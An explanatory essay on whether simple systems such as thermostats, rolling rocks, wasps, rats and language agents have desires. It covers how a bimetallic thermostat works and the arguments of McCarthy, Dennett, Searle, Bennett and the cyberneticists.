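# Do thermostats and rocks have desires? Permissive and demanding definitions of desire and intelligence

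## What does it mean to say that a thermostat or a rock wants something?

A desire is a state of wanting something to be so, such as wanting a friend to recover. Most explanations of why people act involve desires. For example, a woman crosses the street because she wants coffee and believes that the café is on the other side. People also speak of objects as wanting things. A householder might say that the thermostat wants the room at 70°F, and a physicist speaking casually might say that a rock rolling down a hill "wants" to be closer to the centre of the Earth. The rock example comes from *The Road to Wanting*, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on AI risk by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Most people who talk this way would take it back if pressed, but Aristotle would not have, since he thought that seeking the ground was part of a rock's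 nature, as McShea and Babcock recall in *Elusive but everywhere*.

Whether a thermostat or a rock literally wants something depends on what a desire is. Philosophers' definitions range from permissive ones, under which a thermostat has desires, to demanding ones, under which it is doubtful whether a newborn baby has any.

### How a thermostat works

The older kind of household thermostat contains no computer, and nothing in it records the temperature as a number. Its working part is a bimetallic strip: two thin layers of different metals, for instance brass and steel, bonded face to face. Metals lengthen as they warm, and UC Santa Barbara's *Bimetallic strip*, a guide to a physics demonstration, gives the rule:

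ΔL = α L₀ ΔT

L₀ is the starting length, ΔT the change in temperature, ΔL the change in length, and α a constant that differs from metal to metal. For brass α is 18 to 19 millionths per degree Celsius, and for steel it is 10.8 to 12.5 millionths. If separate ten-centimetre strips of brass and steel warmed by ten degrees, the brass would end up less than a hundredth of a millimetre longer than the steel. In a bimetallic strip the two layers cannot slide past each other, so the strip bends toward the steel side when it warms and toward the brass side when it cools. Rowan University's *Bimetallic Strip & Thermostat* demonstrates this with a burner and liquid nitrogen. The end of the strip moves much further than either layer lengthens, which makes the strip useful as a switch.

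In a thermostat the strip usually forms a spiral. One end connects to a power source and to the mechanism that sets the temperature. The other end sits between two electrical contacts, one for the furnace and one for the cooling system. Suppose that the strip reaches the furnace contact just below 70°F and the cooling contact just above 74°F. This thermostat is the standard example from here on. On a cold evening the room cools and the strip bends until it touches the furnace contact, which closes the circuit and starts the furnace. As the room warms, the strip pulls away, the circuit opens, and the furnace stops. Between 70°F and 74°F the strip touches neither contact, so both systems stay off. On a hot afternoon the strip bends the other way until it touches the cooling contact and starts the cooling system, then pulls away as the room cools. Some thermostats also have a short wire under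 the coil, called an anticipator, that gently heats the strip while the furnace is on, so that the furnace shuts off slightly early and the room does not get too warm.

This kind of arrangement is called feedback control. A device measures a quantity and acts to bring it closer to a set value, or in this case a set range. The room stays between 70°F and 74°F in varied weather without anyone attending to it.

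The thermostat does not predict what the furnace will do, search among possible actions or learn from what happens. If its thermometer sticks at 67°F, the heater keeps running. The engineer who designed the device did predict that switching on the heater would warm the room, but *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns against confusing what a designer predicts or wants with what the device does. The engineers behind Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, wanted to beat Garry Kasparov and win fame and promotion, while Deep Blue itself searched through chess moves and had no interest in anyone's promotion. Similarly, "the thermostat wants the room at 70°F" may just be a short, and often true, way of saying that whoever set the dial wants it at 70°F.

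### Desire, belief and direction of fit

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) begins with the example of Nora, a woman who wants tea. Nora will typically make herself a cup, or feel the urge to if she can't have one right away. She will find the thought of tea pleasant and the lack of it unpleasant, her mind will keep returning to tea, and having some will seem like a good idea. A person's desire, then, usually affects their actions, feelings and attention. Rival theories disagree about which of these effects are essential to desire, but we ordinarily don't have to decide because the effects tend to occur together. A thermostat shows something like the action but, as far as anyone can tell, none of the other effects, so we have to decide which are essential before we can say whether it wants anything.

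Most theories also hold that a desire is for a state of affairs, even when ordinary speech mentions only an object. If Nora wants a cup of tea, drinking one soon would satisfy her desire, but owning one and never drinking it would not.

To believe something is to take it to be true. Beliefs are usually distinguished from desires by their "direction of fit", meaning that a belief should match the world, while a desire is for the world to be changed to match it. The idea goes back to an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The shopping list works like a desire. If it includes eggs and the man doesn't buy any, the mistake is in his shopping. The detective's list works like a belief. If it includes eggs that the man never bought, the mistake is in the list, and according to the Routledge Encyclopedia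 of Philosophy's *Intention*, the detective corrects it by changing the list.

Michael Smith tried to replace the metaphor with a description of what beliefs and desires do. Roughly, a belief that p tends to disappear when p appears to the person to be false. A desire that p tends to survive that appearance and disposes the person to bring p about. By this standard, the thermostat comes close to having both. The bend of its strip changes with the room's temperature, as a belief would. The position of the furnace contact, like a desire, stays the same when the room gets cold, and the thermostat turns on the furnace.

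Whether that counts depends on whether a bent strip is a perception, and the account has problems even when applied to people. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, give the example of the apparent puddles that drivers see on a hot road. An experienced driver perceives the road as wet but still firmly believes that it is dry. One could repair Smith's account by requiring that the driver accept the perception as accurate, but accepting it as accurate is already a belief, so the account would then explain belief in terms of belief. Sobel and Copp also describe a fair-weather fan whose desire that her team win disappears whenever the team starts losing, which is how Smith says a belief behaves. These objections cast doubt on using the contrast between the two lists as a test, though not on the contrast itself, because anyone who applies it to a thermostat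 must first settle which of the thermostat's states, if any, are beliefs or perceptions.

### Permissive and demanding definitions

A definition of desire is permissive if very simple systems satisfy it, and demanding if it excludes them by requiring more, such as planning, learning or feeling. The difference is a matter of degree, and both kinds of definition have drawbacks.

The simplest definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers is that an organism desires p if it is disposed to act so as to bring about p. This absurdly implies that a woman with a stutter desires to stutter, because she is disposed to act so as to stutter. The definition excludes thermostats only because it is limited to organisms. If it applied to any system, and switching on a furnace counted as acting, a thermostat would desire a room between 70°F and 74°F. With a slightly looser sense of "act"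 as well, hot coffee would desire to be at room temperature. Under a definition that covers everything, "it wants to" adds no information to "it tends to".

The proposal at the other end is that to desire p is to believe that p is good. Rats seem to want to get away from cats and to be near other rats, yet they do not seem to have any concept of goodness. An infant a few weeks old who cries to be fed presumably has no such concept either. A defender of the proposal can reply that rats and infants, strictly speaking, have no desires. That is hard to accept, since a hungry infant is one of the clearest cases of wanting.

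Definitions of desire can't always be ranked from loose to strict, because one definition can be too loose in some cases and too strict in others. A definition in terms of action wrongly includes the stutter, and it also has trouble with Nora if she wishes she had never been born, since she could do nothing about it. Its defenders may reply that this is a mere wish, not a true desire.

### The test cases

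Seven examples, from the simplest upward, serve to try out each definition:

- a rock, which rolls down a hill until something stops it
- a ball in a bowl, which settles at the lowest point again after a push from any side
- a thermostat, which starts heating below 70°F and cooling above 74°F
- a digger wasp, which drags a paralysed cricket into her burrow as food for her young
- a rat, which presses a lever for food pellets
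- a person, such as Nora with her tea
- an AI agent built on a language model, which keeps its goals and plans as written sentences

People arguing about whether a thermostat or a rock wants something often treat three questions as one: whether the system pursues an outcome, whether it represents that outcome, and whether it feels anything. The answers can differ for the same system.

### Pursuit

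An object pursues an outcome if it keeps heading for it when conditions change or something gets in the way. *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, defines an AI's wants "in the behaviorist sense" in the same way, as a tendency to keep turning back toward some target whatever the obstacle. An object that rolled down a mountain and repeatedly changed course to avoid getting stuck in ravines would qualify, but ordinary rocks get stuck. A thermostat comes closer because it runs the furnace for longer on a colder night, but it can't work around a stuck sensor.

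For a long time, people thought the digger wasp was hardly more flexible. Before taking a cricket into her burrow, she leaves it at the entrance and goes in alone, apparently to inspect. In 1879 the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre reported that he had moved the cricket a few inches away while the wasp was inside. She came out, dragged it back to the entrance, and went in alone again. He did this forty times with one wasp, and she did the same thing every time. Philosophers and cognitive scientists made the story a standard example of mindless routine.

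In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traced the anecdote about the wasp back to its sources and found that the evidence had been mixed from the start. Fabre himself saw wasps in another colony of the same species pull the cricket straight in after a few trials. In the most careful test that Keijzer describes, from 1985, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps to fifteen different places in turn. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times, ten changed their routine, five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. Brockmann thought that even the repetition was probably useful, because prey easily gets stuck in the burrow if the wasp pulls it in backwards. So the wasp is a worse example of blind mechanical behavior than her fame suggests. A wasp that changes her routine after several failures is coping with a kind of obstacle that a thermostat cannot cope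 with.

### Representation

A system might reliably reach an outcome without anything inside it that stands for the outcome. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, explains how psychologists test for this in rats. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then give it the pellets separately, followed by an injection that makes it sick, so that it comes to dislike them. They return the rat to the lever but deliver no pellets, so that it cannot relearn what pressing leads to. If the rat now presses less, it must have connected the lever with the pellet and be acting on what the pellet is currently worth to it. Psychologists call such behaviour goal-directed. Other rats keep pressing for a pellet that they would refuse if offered, and their pressing is a habit, set off by the surroundings. *Goal-directed actions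 and habits in head-fixed mice* describes a gentler version of the test, in which mice first fed for 45 minutes on either the flavoured drink that they had earned by pressing or a different flavour. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the earned flavour.

Habit formation depends on more than the amount of practice. In some set-ups, about 360 rewarded presses are enough to produce a habit. But when Bouton and his colleagues trained rats to press only during a 30-second tone, the rats were still goal-directed after about 1,054 rewarded presses. A habit formed when every tone brought at least one pellet, but not when only half the tones did, although the total number of rewards was the same. Bouton proposes that an animal stops attending to what it is doing once the reward becomes predictable.

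Reliably reaching an outcome doesn't prove that a system represents it. A rat that presses a lever out of habit still gets its pellets for as long as they are worth having, and a thermostat may likewise keep a room warm without representing a warm room. If the thermostat does represent something, it is hard to say what. A lamp close to its temperature-sensing strip will keep the furnace off while the room freezes. One could say that the thermostat aims at a warm room and is mistaken about the temperature, or that it aims only to keep the strip clear of its contacts and succeeds.

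### Feeling

Nora finds it unpleasant to be without tea, but hardly anyone thinks the thermostat finds 67°F unpleasant. Human desires give some reason to doubt that this difference alone settles whether the thermostat wants anything, though many people would say it does. Someone can want new skates for two or three months and feel nothing about them for most of that time. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) suggest in *AI Wellbeing* that if advanced aliens made contact, we could plausibly know that they had beliefs and desires while still being unsure whether they were conscious.

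Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are mainly concerned with the last of the test cases. A language model by itself produces text. A "language agent" surrounds the model with a program that stores observations, goals and plans as sentences and feeds the relevant ones back to the model when it is time to act. Their example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023 and filled with such agents. One agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited every resident, asked what activities they would like and worked their answers into the plan.

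Those conversations are hard to make sense of without mentioning the party, so by any ordinary standard the agent pursued an outcome. The goal was also stored in the agent's memory in plain English, so nobody needs a lever test to infer that it was there, although one can still dispute what a stored sentence means to the agent. The party is not evidence about whether the agent felt anything. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that most theories of desire do not require feeling, and that on those theories the agent wanted the party to happen. But if desire is a disposition to take pleasure in something, and the agent cannot be conscious, then it planned the party without wanting it to happen.

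## Why do some philosophers and computer scientists say that a thermostat has desires?

Unlike the Smallville agent, which had a sentence about a party in its memory, a thermostat contains no sentence about a warm room. Some people who know exactly how thermostats work have still said that they have beliefs and goals. They say this because of how they understand what we are doing when we say that anyone, human or not, believes or wants something, and they don't claim that the device contains anything more than a strip and some contacts.

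### Legitimate and useful ascriptions

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", gave the best-known defence of the claim that a thermostat has desires. His paper *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) sets two standards for saying that a machine believes or wants something. Such a statement is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand the machine, predict what it will do, or repair or improve it.

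McCarthy thought it legitimate but hardly useful to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat, since anyone can understand a thermostat without doing so. He used the example because it is easy to see what ascribing beliefs involves when the device is so simple. He also admitted that he partly wanted to provoke people who considered such talk sloppy.

The less we can find out about a machine's state, the more useful it is to talk about its beliefs. McCarthy's example was a time-sharing system, a program that divides one computer among many users. If it won't run a user's job, a technician might guess that it believes the user has just had his turn, or that it believes he has used up his quota. She can test either guess without knowing much about how the program works. Even the complete program might not help her, because she usually can't observe its state and a simulation might run a billion times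 too slowly. McCarthy added that talk of beliefs is perhaps never logically required, even for people.

He also ascribed mental qualities one at a time. He wrote that present machines have "rather varied little minds", and he refused to answer critics who say that a machine has no mental qualities unless it can also do something else.

### What makes an ascription a good one?

McCarthy wrote B(s,p) for the claim that a machine in state s believes the sentence p. For a thermostat, B is a short table. In the state where the strip touches the furnace contact, for instance, the thermostat believes "The room is too cold." But anyone can write a table like this for anything, including a teapot, so McCarthy needed a way to tell good tables from bad ones. He wrote β(W,M,B) for the claim that B is a good notion of belief for the machine M in the world W. "Good" means that the table gives the machine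 the beliefs we would expect it to have, whether or not those beliefs are true. His main conditions were roughly these:

- the beliefs include some obvious consequences of one another
- they change in a reasonable way, for example in response to observation, and not too quickly
- they are as consistent as possible
- the machine does what it believes will achieve its goals
- if the machine makes assertions, it believes them, unless it has a goal that involves lying
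- the table contains no more beliefs than it needs to account for what the machine does

McCarthy treats goals as a special kind of belief, of the form "It would be good if ...". This is close to the proposal that to desire something is to believe that it is good, which seemed too demanding for rats and infants. His version is permissive because he requires so little of a belief. The sentence p is in the language of whoever is describing the machine, and the machine need not contain or understand it. McCarthy said that a thermostat can believe "The room is too cold" without having the concept of "too cold".

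The last condition deals with stones. Suppose that two tables, B₁ and B₂, account equally well for everything a machine does, and that B₂ includes all the beliefs in B₁ and some more:

∀s,p (B₁(s,p) → B₂(s,p)), but not the other way round

McCarthy would then choose B₁. On his account, a stone in a field has no beliefs. One could credit it with the belief that it is in the right place and the goal of staying there, but it never changes or does anything, so an empty table accounts for its behaviour just as well. McCarthy drew this conclusion only for stones "that don't change and don't behave", so it doesn't settle whether a rolling stone has beliefs.

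The case for ascribing beliefs and goals to a thermostat is stronger. McCarthy described one that turns the heat on a degree below the setting and off a degree above it. He ascribed to it three possible beliefs ("The room is too cold", "The room is too hot" and "The room is OK") and one goal, that the room should be OK. The beliefs are consistent, come from observation, and lead to action that serves the goal. He ascribed to it no beliefs about whether the heat is on, who won the Battle of Waterloo, or what it believes. McCarthy conceded that describing a thermostat this way has only modest benefit, but he pointed out that the same three beliefs fit thermostats that measure temperature in different ways.

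### The heating in McCarthy's house

McCarthy's own heating system gave him a better example. Thermostats upstairs and downstairs controlled the flow of hot water to each area, and another controlled the furnace to keep the water hot. When it got too hot upstairs, the question was whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken. A controller had tried to turn off the water but couldn't, because a valve was stuck. While they waited for a new valve, the household shut down the whole system until the house had cooled, then let both areas warm up together. McCarthy remarked that the system was physically capable of doing the same but didn't have the knowledge or the will.

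The mental words are useful here because they separate faults that need different repairs. A thermostat with a false belief needs a new sensor, while one that tries and fails needs a plumber. Physical descriptions such as "the sensor reads low" and "the valve is stuck" would separate the faults just as well. The story therefore shows that people can reason correctly about a heating system in terms of beliefs and attempts, but not that they would lose anything by using physical descriptions instead.

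McCarthy did not think that a machine's complexity determines whether we can ascribe beliefs or goals to it. In a note, he observed that cars are more complex than thermostats, yet it is hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to them, and that the same may be true of a computer's hardware considered apart from its programs. He didn't explain why, but his conditions suggest a reason. A car mostly does what the driver's hands and feet make it do, so no short list of beliefs and goals would account for its movements.

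More than one table might also fit the same machine. McCarthy expected this to be rare. He compared finding a table to breaking a code, where two different solutions almost never turn up unless the message is very short. In notes from 1986, he put the threshold for a simple substitution cipher at around 20 letters. But a thermostat with three states is like a very short message. One table that fits it lists beliefs about the room, and another lists only beliefs about the thermostat's own strip. McCarthy's rule was that a machine believes something if that belief appears in all the reasonably good tables, and these two have no beliefs in common. He could reply that the table about the room is better, since he preferred tables that apply to a whole family of machines and not every thermostat has a strip. That may be enough to choose between the tables, but it makes what one thermostat believes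 depend on how other thermostats work.

### Three ways to predict what something will do

The philosopher Daniel Dennett reached a similar view in *True Believers* (1981) by thinking about prediction. He described three strategies for prediction, which he called stances.

Someone who takes the physical stance works out what a thing will do from what it is made of and the laws of physics. A cook does this, in a modest way, when she foresees what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the physical details and assumes that the thing will work as its design requires. Most people can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. (If someone has pumped the clock full of liquid helium, they had better go back to physics.)

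Taking the intentional stance means treating a thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. Then we predict that it will act in the way that would satisfy those desires if its beliefs were true. Dennett's rule for beliefs is to assume that the thing believes the truths that matter to its interests and that it has been in a position to learn. The basic desires he attributes to people include survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain.

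All three strategies can predict what the standard thermostat will do when the room falls to 66°F. An engineer could calculate how far the strip will bend. A householder could read the dial and assume that the device works. Or someone could reason that the thermostat wants the room between 70°F and 74°F, has noticed that it is colder than that, and will therefore start the furnace.

The intentional stance is usually the only practical way to predict what people will do. It rarely tells us exactly what someone will do, but it rules out a great deal. A chess player typically has many legal moves and perhaps half a dozen sensible ones, and we can be fairly confident that she will choose one of those. Dennett thought that the strategy also works on most mammals, which is why trappers think about what an animal knows and wants to avoid. It even works on clams and apple trees. We can describe a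 clam as staying shut for as long as it believes there is danger nearby, and some varieties of apple tree as more cautious than others about concluding that spring has arrived. An electrician once used the same kind of language to tell Dennett how to protect a water pump from lightning. He said that lightning always wants the best way to ground but can be tricked into taking a worse one, and that the solution was to make a better path more obvious to it.

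Dennett knew that some of these were metaphors and that others might be frauds. He still declined to sort the things that really have beliefs and desires from those we merely find it handy to treat as if they did, because he thought the job would either go on forever or end by decree. He claimed that anything whose behaviour we can predict "reliably and voluminously" from the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense. Taking that stance means attributing beliefs and desires together, so on his view any such believer also has desires.

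### The lectern

Dennett himself raised the obvious objection that if something is a believer whenever it behaves as a rational agent with some belief and desire would, then everything is a believer. His example was a lectern in a lecture room. A rational agent that believed it was at the centre of the civilised world, and wanted above all to stay there, would stay put, as the lectern does.

His answer was that the intentional stance doesn't help us predict what the lectern will do. We already knew that it would do nothing, and we chose a belief and a desire to fit. McCarthy would reach the same conclusion for a different reason, because an empty table accounts for a lectern as well as a stone.

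Dennett's answer creates a problem for the thermostat example. An engineer who understands the bimetallic strip gains no predictive power from talk of wanting either, which raises the question of whether the thermostat has desires for the householder but not for the engineer. Dennett thought it would be intolerable for something to be a believer from one observer's point of view but not from a cleverer observer's. He said that we choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that how well it works is an objective fact. Yet the stance works perfectly on the lectern, and his answer excludes the lectern only because of a fact about us, that we already knew what it would do.

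Dennett's better reply rests on the word "voluminously". Whoever uses it, the intentional stance yields one prediction about the lectern, a handful about the thermostat and an enormous number about a person. On this reading the thermostat barely qualifies, and Dennett did call it about as degenerate a case as could hold anyone's attention. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a LessWrong essay about what AI safety researchers can learn from Dennett, goes further than he did and denies that there is any observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent. It recommends asking how much sense it makes to treat the system as an agent, given what we know about it. Some researchers have since tried to answer that question with a formula.

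### Giving the thermostat more to do

Dennett was willing to grant the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs and fewer desires, but he then removed most of their content. The thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler, and the same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to different equipment. We can say only that it believes that something has too much of some property F, and that if it wants the thing to be less F it should do some action K. Its beliefs are about a particular boiler only because someone attached it to that boiler.

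Now suppose we improve the thermostat. We give it an eye that can recognize people huddled and shivering, and an ear so that they can tell it how cold they are. We teach it enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. We let it choose the fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. Each of its internal states now has more possible causes and more effects on its behavior, and the device becomes harder to move to another job. If someone attached it to a water tank, it would detect the change in its surroundings and respond, whereas the simple thermostat would not register the difference. If we keep adding abilities, eventually only one interpretation of the device is practical, and then we say that it has beliefs about heat and about this particular room.

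Dennett concluded that there is "no magic moment" at which a thermostat turns into something that really represents the world. He is probably right, but it doesn't follow that a simple thermostat represents anything. Night turns into day gradually too, but midnight is not daytime. Dennett himself said the differences of degree are so great that understanding a thermostat tells us very little about how a person works inside.

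### Searle's objection

The philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, thought that McCarthy's claim that machines as simple as thermostats have beliefs was absurd. Searle wrote that if McCarthy is right, the "hunk of metal on the wall" has beliefs in exactly the same sense that our spouses and children do. He asserted without argument that the study of the mind starts from such facts as that humans have beliefs and thermostats don't, so any theory that denies this is false.

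Searle's argument begs the question against McCarthy, because they disagree about whether thermostats have beliefs. Philosophers do often test definitions against clear cases. If a definition implies that a woman with a stutter desires to stutter, for example, we reject the definition. But nobody, on reflection, defends that implication, whereas McCarthy and Dennett have reflected on the thermostat and do defend the claim that it has beliefs. They can also explain why its beliefs seem so odd to us: it has very few, and those few have little content. Theories also sometimes overturn claims that once seemed obvious, as when zoologists decided that whales are not fish. Searle's verdict on the thermostat is therefore some evidence against a permissive theory, since most people share it, but it can't refute the theory by itself.

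One of Searle's objections was that if thermostats have beliefs, then so do telephones, adding machines and light switches. Minds would be everywhere, and a theory of mind would fail at its main task of explaining how minds differ from livers and thermostats. It is fair to expect a theory of mind to explain this. McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, replied that he had never credited all machinery with beliefs. He said we should ascribe beliefs only where that is the best way to express what someone knows about a system, as it sometimes is with thermostats. If you tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, the child will understand what is going to happen to the furnace. McCarthy compared counting thermostats among the things with beliefs to counting 0 and 1 among the numbers, even though nobody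 needs a number system for sets with no members or only one.

The reply answers the objection that McCarthy's view gives everything a mind, but it also weakens his case for thermostats. His rule about economy excludes beliefs for a stone because a stone does nothing. A light switch does something, so to exclude it McCarthy also has to say that beliefs are not the best way to express what we know about light switches. But the same is true of thermostats for anyone who has seen inside one. McCarthy also compares thermostats to 0 and 1, which mathematicians include as numbers because arithmetic works better with them. For that comparison to hold, he would have to show that a theory of belief works better when it includes thermostats.

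Searle also noted that real beliefs can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or rational. McCarthy had already said that he wouldn't respond to demands for further abilities, but this one bears on his own standard of legitimacy, under which an ascription has to express the same information about a machine as about a person. If we learn that a woman believes the room is too cold, we can expect her to reach for a sweater, complain, close the window or change her mind when someone shows her a thermometer. We can expect a thermostat that believes this to turn on the furnace. The two statements probably don't express the same information.

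Searle argued that we describe tools in terms that literally apply only to us because tools are extensions of our purposes. We say, for example, that an automatic door knows when to open because of its photoelectric cell. His explanation fits "the thermostat wants the room at 70°F", which is often just a way of saying what the householder wants. It fits less well when we say that the candle fools the thermostat, because the householder may not be fooled, so the sentence doesn't describe the householder's state of mind.

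### One mechanism or many

Searle left it unclear what a thermostat would have to do differently to count as wanting something. Jonathan Bennett, who was on Dennett's side, gave a more precise answer in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993). He began by asking why we ever explain an animal's movements by its wants, when in principle we could explain each movement chemically, and chemical explanations are deeper and more exact. He thought it wasn't enough to answer that we often don't know the chemistry, or that we are free to talk however we like. Bennett thought that Dennett often sounded as if he held the second view, and that this was how thermostats came into the discussion.

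Bennett's own answer, which he called the unity condition, was that talk of wanting can bring together events that would otherwise have nothing in common. A sea creature might wave its tentacles and bring them to its mouth whenever it detects a trace of a certain chemical in the water. One kind of stimulus always produces one kind of movement, and that is enough to explain the behavior, so we add nothing by saying that the creature wants food and thinks this is how to get some.

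An animal, by contrast, may get food by running, swimming, climbing and killing, in response to various smells and sounds. No one stimulus or movement is common to every case. But in each case the animal can do something that will get it food, and it does so. To allow for mistakes, Bennett also included situations that resemble, to the animal, ones in which food is available. Because we can't describe this pattern without mentioning food, we are entitled to say that the animal wants food. Describing the pattern this way also lets us make predictions that we couldn't make otherwise, such as "It will go after that rabbit somehow."

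For such predictions to be more than luck, there has to be some reason why the animal's various habits all tend to bring it food. Bennett thought that either evolution or learning could supply one. Evolution may have preserved the habits because they fed the animal's ancestors, or the animal may have learned from experience what works. (Fred Dretske built his own theory on learning alone.)

Bennett concluded that a standard thermostat fails the unity condition, because a single fact about its strip covers every episode, as the chemical does for the sea creature. The room may be cold because of a frost, an open window or a broken pane, but each time the strip cools, bends and closes the same circuit. On hot days it bends the other way and closes a different one. Bennett suggested that this failure could explain why so many people feel that it is simply wrong to talk about what a thermostat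 wants. The failure has nothing to do with the thermostat being an artefact. Dennett's improved thermostat, which might deal with the cold by lighting the boiler, ordering fuel or checking the weather stripping, would meet the condition to some extent.

McCarthy could object that talk of beliefs does unify something, because it captures what thermostats with different mechanisms have in common. That is true, but Bennett's condition concerns the different things that one individual does, and a thermostat has only one way to start the furnace.

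Bennett's approach also helps with the lamp that keeps the strip warm while the room freezes, where it was hard to say whether the thermostat had made a mistake. He discussed an animal that snaps at flies and sometimes catches a bit of windblown bark. If it also catches flies in other ways, and ignores bark at every other opportunity, we have reason to think it wants flies and was wrong about the bark. A thermostat does nothing else that involves warm rooms, so nothing it does could show what it is aiming at. For machines this simple, Bennett advises that we stop looking for an answer. We can say that no error has occurred and still hold that animals and people make mistakes.

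He thought that the comparison with thermostats had some value. To have anything even resembling a desire, he thought, something must at least do A because it wants G and thinks that A is the way to get G. Thermostats have this "bare skeleton", but ordinary vending machines don't. A vending machine never does anything to get coins, which are what it might be thought to want.

### Observers who need only physics

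If we talk about desires in order to predict behavior and find patterns, then perhaps only observers with limited minds need to do so. Dennett took this objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Suppose Martians knew enough physics to predict everything we do by tracking our particles. They would understand us as fully as an engineer understands a thermostat. If a thermostat has no desires from the engineer's point of view, then we seem to have none from the Martians'.

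Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something real. In his example, they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and predict every movement of his fingers and every vibration of his vocal cords. But he or countless other people could have placed the order in countless other ways, with the same effect on the market. If the Martians don't see that all these physically different events would have been the same order, they have missed a pattern in the world. Similarly, someone who doesn't realise that many different devices could serve as a spark plug hasn't understood the engine.

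Dennett then imagined a prediction contest between a human and a Martian. A woman's husband telephones to say that he is coming home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating, among much else, that the car will brake at an intersection five miles away and avoid a collision. The human's success without such calculations would look like magic to the Martian.

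Such Martians might also be impossible. McCarthy had considered a similar case in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to how many of their eight neighbours are on. People can build computers out of these cells, so McCarthy imagined a population of robots made of them. The robots know the laws of their world and exactly how it began, but they can't calculate what will happen next, because any simulation they run is slower than the world itself. No quicker method could always work, because a robot could use it to predict its own behaviour and then do something else. McCarthy suspected, but admitted he couldn't prove, that a robot would have to ascribe beliefs and purposes to the others to succeed. If so, even perfect knowledge of physics wouldn't remove the practical need to ascribe them.

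Dennett's reply depends on what it takes for a pattern to be real, not on a practical need. He returned to the subject in *Real Patterns* (1991). *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* gives the usual reading, that a pattern is real if it lets us compress the data, meaning describe them more briefly than by listing them. Tyler Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how far this commits Dennett to the reality of beliefs and desires. He proposes a stricter test, under which a system has a pattern only if a short computer program could translate the system's physical states into that pattern.

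Martians who tracked only a thermostat's atoms might miss a real pattern, which is that a quite different device could keep the room just as warm. But Dennett defended human beliefs and desires by arguing that some patterns in our behaviour are visible only from the intentional stance. The thermostat's pattern is visible from the design stance, which describes it as a device that keeps the room between 70°F and 74°F. A Martian who knew this, and knew how the strip worked, would learn nothing more about the thermostat by being told that it wants the room to be warm.

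## Does a rock rolling downhill want to reach the bottom?

McCarthy's reason for denying beliefs to stones covers only stones that stay put and do nothing. A rock rolling downhill travels in one direction, gets over small bumps, and stops somewhere we could have predicted. If a thermostat wants a warm room because it keeps bringing one about, it isn't obvious why the rock doesn't want to be at the bottom of the hill. Most people who think thermostats have desires would like to exclude the rock, but that is harder to justify than it sounds.

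### Purpose as feedback

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. As Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, this work led to a short essay on purpose that became central to cybernetics, a new field concerned with complex systems. In that essay, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow tried to define purpose by considering only what an object does to its surroundings and what its surroundings do to it, ignoring what the object is made of and how its parts fit together.

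"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" counts any change in an object relative to its surroundings as behaviour. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy, and passive if all the energy comes from outside, as when someone throws a stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if we may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object "reaches a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. A torpedo that seeks its target is an example. A clock's designer had a purpose, but the clock has none of its own because its hands aren't heading for any final position. A gun has no purpose of its own either, since someone can fire it at random.

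Purposeful behaviour may also involve negative feedback, which means that the object's distance from its goal at each moment controls what it does next. When feedback goes wrong, a machine steering toward a moving light may overshoot, turn back too sharply, and swing more and more widely until it misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues pointed out that patients with disease of the cerebellum have much the same trouble lifting a glass of water to their lips. The hand swings further and further as the glass approaches, and the water spills. They suggested that the main function of the cerebellum is to control this kind of feedback. The comparison between people and machines therefore led to a hypothesis about the brain, unlike the claim that a lectern wants to stay where it is.

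The thermostat fits their scheme if we count the furnace as part of the system, since the thermostat alone supplies almost none of the energy. The system burns fuel, tends toward a certain condition and corrects its errors. It doesn't predict anything, so it is more like an amoeba, which follows whatever attracts it, than a cat, which runs to where the mouse will be.

The rolling rock meets one requirement that the clock doesn't, because it reaches a final condition. But it carries no fuel, so its behaviour seems passive. Arguably, a rock on a hilltop stores energy from whatever lifted it there, as a wound spring does. Even so, the rock doesn't correct its error when it comes to rest against a tree.

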